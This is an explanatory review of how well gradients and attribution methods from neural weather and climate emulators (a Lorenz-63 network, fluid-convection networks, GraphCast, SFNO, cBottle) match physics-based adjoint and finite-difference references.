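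Gradients of physics-based models need checking too. In *WRF-JAX v1.1.28*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewrote a standard regional weather model in code that software can differentiate. They computed gradients through 100 time steps and compared them with finite differences in 500 random directions for each variable. The median difference was between 2.6% and 10.1%, depending on the variable and the size of the perturbation. Some of the model's rules for clouds and radiation use thresholds and lookup tables. The program has to approximate the derivatives of these rules or follow only the active branch, so the reference gradients for complex systems like this one are themselves approximate.

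### An emulator of the Lorenz-63 system

The reference is exact, apart from solver error, in the simple chaotic system that *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses as a test case. Lorenz-63 is a much-simplified model of convection with three variables:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

With σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the state circles one of two wing-shaped lobes and switches between them at irregular intervals. The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU units to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead. On unseen data it reached an R² of 0.9999, so its typical error was about 1% of the output's standard deviation. Such accuracy doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient, as the rippled line in the first section showed.

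Attribution methods compute different quantities, so the researchers built three references. Each uses a common method's formula but replaces the network's gradient with the tangent-linear Jacobian J, whose entry Jₒᵢ is the derivative of output o with respect to input i.

| Reference | Formula | Matching methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent-linear model | Jₒᵢ(x) | Saliency (plain gradient) |
| State-weighted | xᵢ · Jₒᵢ(x) | Input times gradient, LRP |
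| Path-integrated | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of Jₒᵢ from x′ to x | Integrated gradients, Shapley values |

The baseline x′ is the system's mean state. Shapley values average the effect of adding a feature over all combinations of the other features. The state-weighted and path-integrated references are new constructions rather than established physical quantities.

The researchers compared seven methods with each reference at 500 points, using four measures of agreement:

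- **Sign agreement:** the share of scores with the same sign as the reference, leaving out the smallest quarter of the reference values.
- **Dominant-variable accuracy:** how often the method and the reference pick the same input as the most influential one.
- **Rank correlation:** how well the method orders the three inputs by importance at each point, averaged over points and outputs.
- **Magnitude correlation:** the correlation between the absolute scores and the absolute reference values, pooled over all points.

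Each family of methods scored highest against its own reference, and the gap was much larger for magnitudes than for signs:

| Comparison | Sign agreement | Magnitude correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching reference | 0.90–1.00 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Another family's reference | 0.65–0.76 | 0.19–0.33 |

The matching magnitude correlations exclude one version of LRP, the α1β0 rule, which passes back only positive contributions. Its signed scores had a correlation of 0.68 with input times gradient, compared with 0.95 for the epsilon and gamma rules. The low values in the second row don't mean that the methods are unfaithful, because integrated gradients measures something different from the plain tangent-linear model.

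According to the paper, signs still agree fairly often in mismatched comparisons because the Lorenz equations fix the sign of each Jacobian entry. This can't be the full explanation, because multiplying an entry by a negative state reverses its sign. On the attractor, the set of states the system settles into, z is always positive, while x and y are negative half the time. In these coordinates, the tangent-linear model and its state-weighted version should agree in sign on about two thirds of their entries, before the smallest entries are excluded. A sign agreement of 0.67 can therefore be little better than chance.

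### Where the emulator's gradients are wrong

The high matching scores don't show how much error growth varies across the attractor. Small errors grow slowly on the lobes and quickly in the corridor between them. At the centre of a lobe, the eigenvalues of J(0.25) have magnitudes of 1.02, 1.02 and 0.03. On the line x = y = 0, starting from z = 15, a perturbation can grow roughly eightfold in the same time.

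The researchers treated each method's nine scores at a point as a vector and measured its error as one minus the cosine of the angle between it and the reference. They compared this error with the anisotropy of J, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. For six of the seven methods, the error against the matching reference fell as anisotropy rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The emulator's forecast error rose with anisotropy, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.23. Sensitivities and attributions therefore tended to be least accurate on the lobes, where forecasts tended to be best.

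In this system, strong error growth guarantees high anisotropy, although anisotropy doesn't measure error growth directly. The Lorenz equations shrink every small volume at the same rate, so the three singular values of J(0.25) always multiply to about 0.033. If the largest is 8, the anisotropy must be at least 125.

Local error growth thus helps predict the disagreement, but the relationship is the reverse of what a simple stability test would suggest. A test based on the finite-time Lyapunov exponent would flag attributions in the corridor, where their directions were most accurate, and pass those in the lobes, where their directions were least accurate.

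The researchers conclude that the network has learned the dynamics in the corridor, whereas on the lobes many wrong sensitivities would still give good forecasts. But part of the pattern may arise because the same absolute error lowers the cosine more where the true Jacobian is smaller. Suppose the network's Jacobian is wrong by a matrix of norm 0.2 at right angles to the true one. The cosine falls short of 1 by 0.0003 if the true Jacobian has a norm of 8, but by 0.009, almost 30 times as much, if its norm is 1.5. Comparing absolute errors in the two regions would show how much better the network has learned the corridor.

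The thinness of the attractor may also contribute. The attractor is nearly a surface, so training data from it contain little information about what happens when a state moves off that surface. As in the example with x₁ and x₂, a network could fit the data well with many different gradients in the direction off the surface.

The equations also allow a check that the study did not report. The determinant of the network's Jacobian should be about 0.033 everywhere, because its absolute value is the product of the singular values. Any other value would show that the sensitivities are wrong without requiring a tangent-linear calculation, but the correct value would not show that the individual entries are right.

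Known equations also complicate the use of max-sensitivity. If the true response changes quickly between neighbouring states, a correct attribution must too. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that an unstable explanation may be physically realistic at tipping points.

### Four networks that imitate a convecting fluid

In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on a much larger system, a two-dimensional fluid heated from below and cooled from above. They simulated its temperature and velocity on a 128-by-64 grid and trained four networks on the same 50 simulations. Two of the networks, FNO and AFNO, process the fields as combinations of waves. The other two use attention, Swin Transformer within small windows and IFactFormer-RB along one axis of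 the grid at a time.

The forecast quantity was the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead. For 20 unseen simulations, Chen and colleagues computed its gradient with respect to the earlier temperatures and velocities, using both the networks and an adjoint of the simulation. Because the networks learned from the same simulation that the adjoint came from, differences in resolution or missing physical processes can't explain a mismatch between the two gradients.

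They compared each network's gradient ĝ with the adjoint gradient g using the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) and the relative error, ‖ĝ − g‖ / ‖g‖.

For the network that computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, the relative error is 2.8 even though the cosine similarity is 0.83, because the gradient is much too long. The results for the fluid were as follows:

| Network | Forecast accuracy | Mean relative error of gradient | Mean cosine similarity |
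|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | Best | About 0.6 | About 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | Second | Close to 2 | About 0.3 |
| AFNO | Third | About 1.4 | About 0.5 |
| FNO | Fourth | Close to 2 | About 0.3 |

Three of the four networks had gradients with a relative error above 1, which is worse than a gradient of zero everywhere would have. Yet all four forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, but its gradients agreed with the adjoint no better than those of FNO, the worst forecaster. Swin Transformer's temperature gradient had patches of mixed sign where the adjoint had a continuous band of mostly one sign.

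For Swin Transformer, a relative error of 2 and a cosine of 0.3 imply a gradient roughly twice as long as the true one. A bound on gradient size could not have revealed this without the adjoint, because the correct length cannot be determined from the network alone. Shortening the gradient would not help much, since with a cosine of 0.3 even the best length leaves a relative error of 0.95.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the gradients or the networks were wrong by applying the same finite perturbations to the simulation and to each network. Each network's gradient closely predicted that network's response, but the response differed from the simulation's. The gradients therefore described the networks correctly, but the networks had learned the wrong sensitivities. These errors matter for forecasting as well as explanation, because forecasters often perturb the initial state to estimate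 how uncertain a forecast is.

The networks were trained to predict states, which constrains their derivatives only indirectly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the windows in Swin Transformer may fragment its gradients, but they did not vary one design feature at a time, and the networks also differed in size and in the smoothness of their activation functions. Four networks are too few to tell how often good forecasts come with bad gradients, and in this group the best forecaster also had the best gradients.

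### Weather models against physics-based adjoints

GraphCast passed Tian and colleagues' finite-difference check, but its sensitivities looked physically wrong. The researchers compared it with MPAS-A, a conventional weather model, over six hours on 1 January 2022. When they changed the wind at one point in a jet stream, both models responded downstream, but only GraphCast also kept a strong response at the original point. When they traced a temperature back six hours, MPAS-A showed a wave pattern upstream, while GraphCast showed temperature sensitivity only at the same point.

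The form of the network may explain this. GraphCast predicts the change over six hours and adds it to the current state, like one layer of a residual network, so its Jacobian has the form I + A. In a jet of 50 metres per second, air travels about 1,080 kilometres in six hours, so the true sensitivity at the starting point should be small. The learned part A would have to cancel the identity matrix almost exactly. Training on real weather may not produce this cancellation, because real weather states rarely differ at a single grid point. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

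GraphCast's sensitivity to humidity was about ten times that of MPAS-A, but this is weaker evidence of an error because the MPAS-A adjoint leaves out convection and radiation, two of the main ways humidity affects temperature. NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for air motion with neural networks for processes such as clouds, showed plausible upstream patterns but noise between vertical levels. Tian and colleagues think the noise probably comes from the neural networks.

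Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results for Xynthia, a storm that hit Europe in 2010. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, they used the gradients of a neural network called SFNO to compute how the storm's winds over the Bay of Biscay depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. They compared these gradients with published results from the adjoint of a physics-based model. Both highlighted a narrow filament of moist air west of Portugal, and the patterns for temperature and north–south wind were also very similar.

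The comparison was only visual because the two models used different initial data, variables and grids. SFNO's sensitivities were blurrier, had lower peaks and included a signal high in the atmosphere with no known physical cause. They also depended heavily on geopotential, a variable related to the height of pressure surfaces. Geopotential is closely tied to temperature and pressure, so the network may have learned to use one of several correlated inputs, as in the example with x₁ and x₂.

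Baño-Medina and colleagues also tested adding a gradient-based perturbation to the initial state and, separately, subtracting it. The wind energy rose by up to 70 m²/s² in one case and fell by up to 70 m²/s² in the other. This symmetry suggests that the response was nearly linear over 36 hours. A single gradient is a linear approximation whichever model it comes from, so the truncation error described in the previous section applies to both neural networks and adjoint models, although Baño-Medina and colleagues argue that gradients from neural networks, unlike those from adjoint models, don't depend on an assumption of linearity.

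The largest comparison also favours the networks. In *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) report that sensitivities from machine learning and physics-based adjoints had a correlation of at least 0.7 in more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. Their presentation gives few details of the method, and a high correlation does not show that the sensitivities are similar in size.

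Their example of this agreement uses GraphCast, the same network that did poorly in Tian and colleagues' test. The two results may be compatible, because Tian and colleagues explained the temperature at a single point after six hours. An error at one grid point could matter much less for a forecast quantity that covers a wider area at a longer lead time.

### Checks without a matching adjoint

Many systems have no adjoint to compare the gradients with. Chen and colleagues studied one such case, a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They averaged its gradients over 11 events. The main patterns remained when they left out individual events, the gradients predicted the network's response to finite perturbations, and the patterns matched known precursors of El Niño.

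Only the comparison with known precursors tests whether the network learned the right sensitivities. In the fluid experiment, Swin Transformer's gradients were badly wrong even though they predicted the network's own responses. A network can also make the same mistake in every event. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the El Niño result as consistent with established dynamics rather than as direct validation.

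In *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025) found a clearer gap between the two kinds of test. Their model, cBottle, turns random noise into a state of the atmosphere by solving a differential equation, given the sea surface temperatures, the date and the time of day. To save memory, they computed the gradient by solving the equation backward from the finished state. As with the neural ODEs discussed earlier, the recovered states can contain errors, so the gradient needs a finite-difference check even when it is used only to describe the model.

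They kept the noise fixed, changed the other inputs and compared the actual change in the output with the change the gradient predicted. For the sunlight reflected from a patch of the North Atlantic, the typical error was 0.76 watts per square metre. This check is weaker than one with random directions. Each comparison tests only a sum over all the inputs, so errors in individual scores can cancel.

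Dobra and colleagues next estimated how sea surface temperatures affect the Earth's net radiation, averaged over 2,536 samples from 1971 to 2020. The gradients predicted yearly changes in the model's output to within 0.07 watts per square metre. But in the Pacific, the sensitivities were 10 to 100 times as large as those in a reference based on conventional climate models. The reference was calculated by warming large patches of ocean instead of single grid cells. This could explain why its map is smoother, but it doesn't obviously explain why the values differ so much. Dobra and colleagues suspect the model's dependence on the date contributes to the difference. They also say the finite-difference check confirms the algorithm but not the physical meaning of the result.

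A second network can partly check a model's gradients. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the initial conditions of 732 past forecasts, knowing the weather that followed. The adjustments reduced GraphCast's error at ten days by 86%. When they gave the same initial conditions to another network, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, at four days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments correct errors in GraphCast as well as errors in the initial data. Pangu-Weather has errors of its own, so even perfect initial conditions might not have helped it as much. Still, the gradients partly reflect GraphCast's errors and shouldn't be read simply as facts about the atmosphere.
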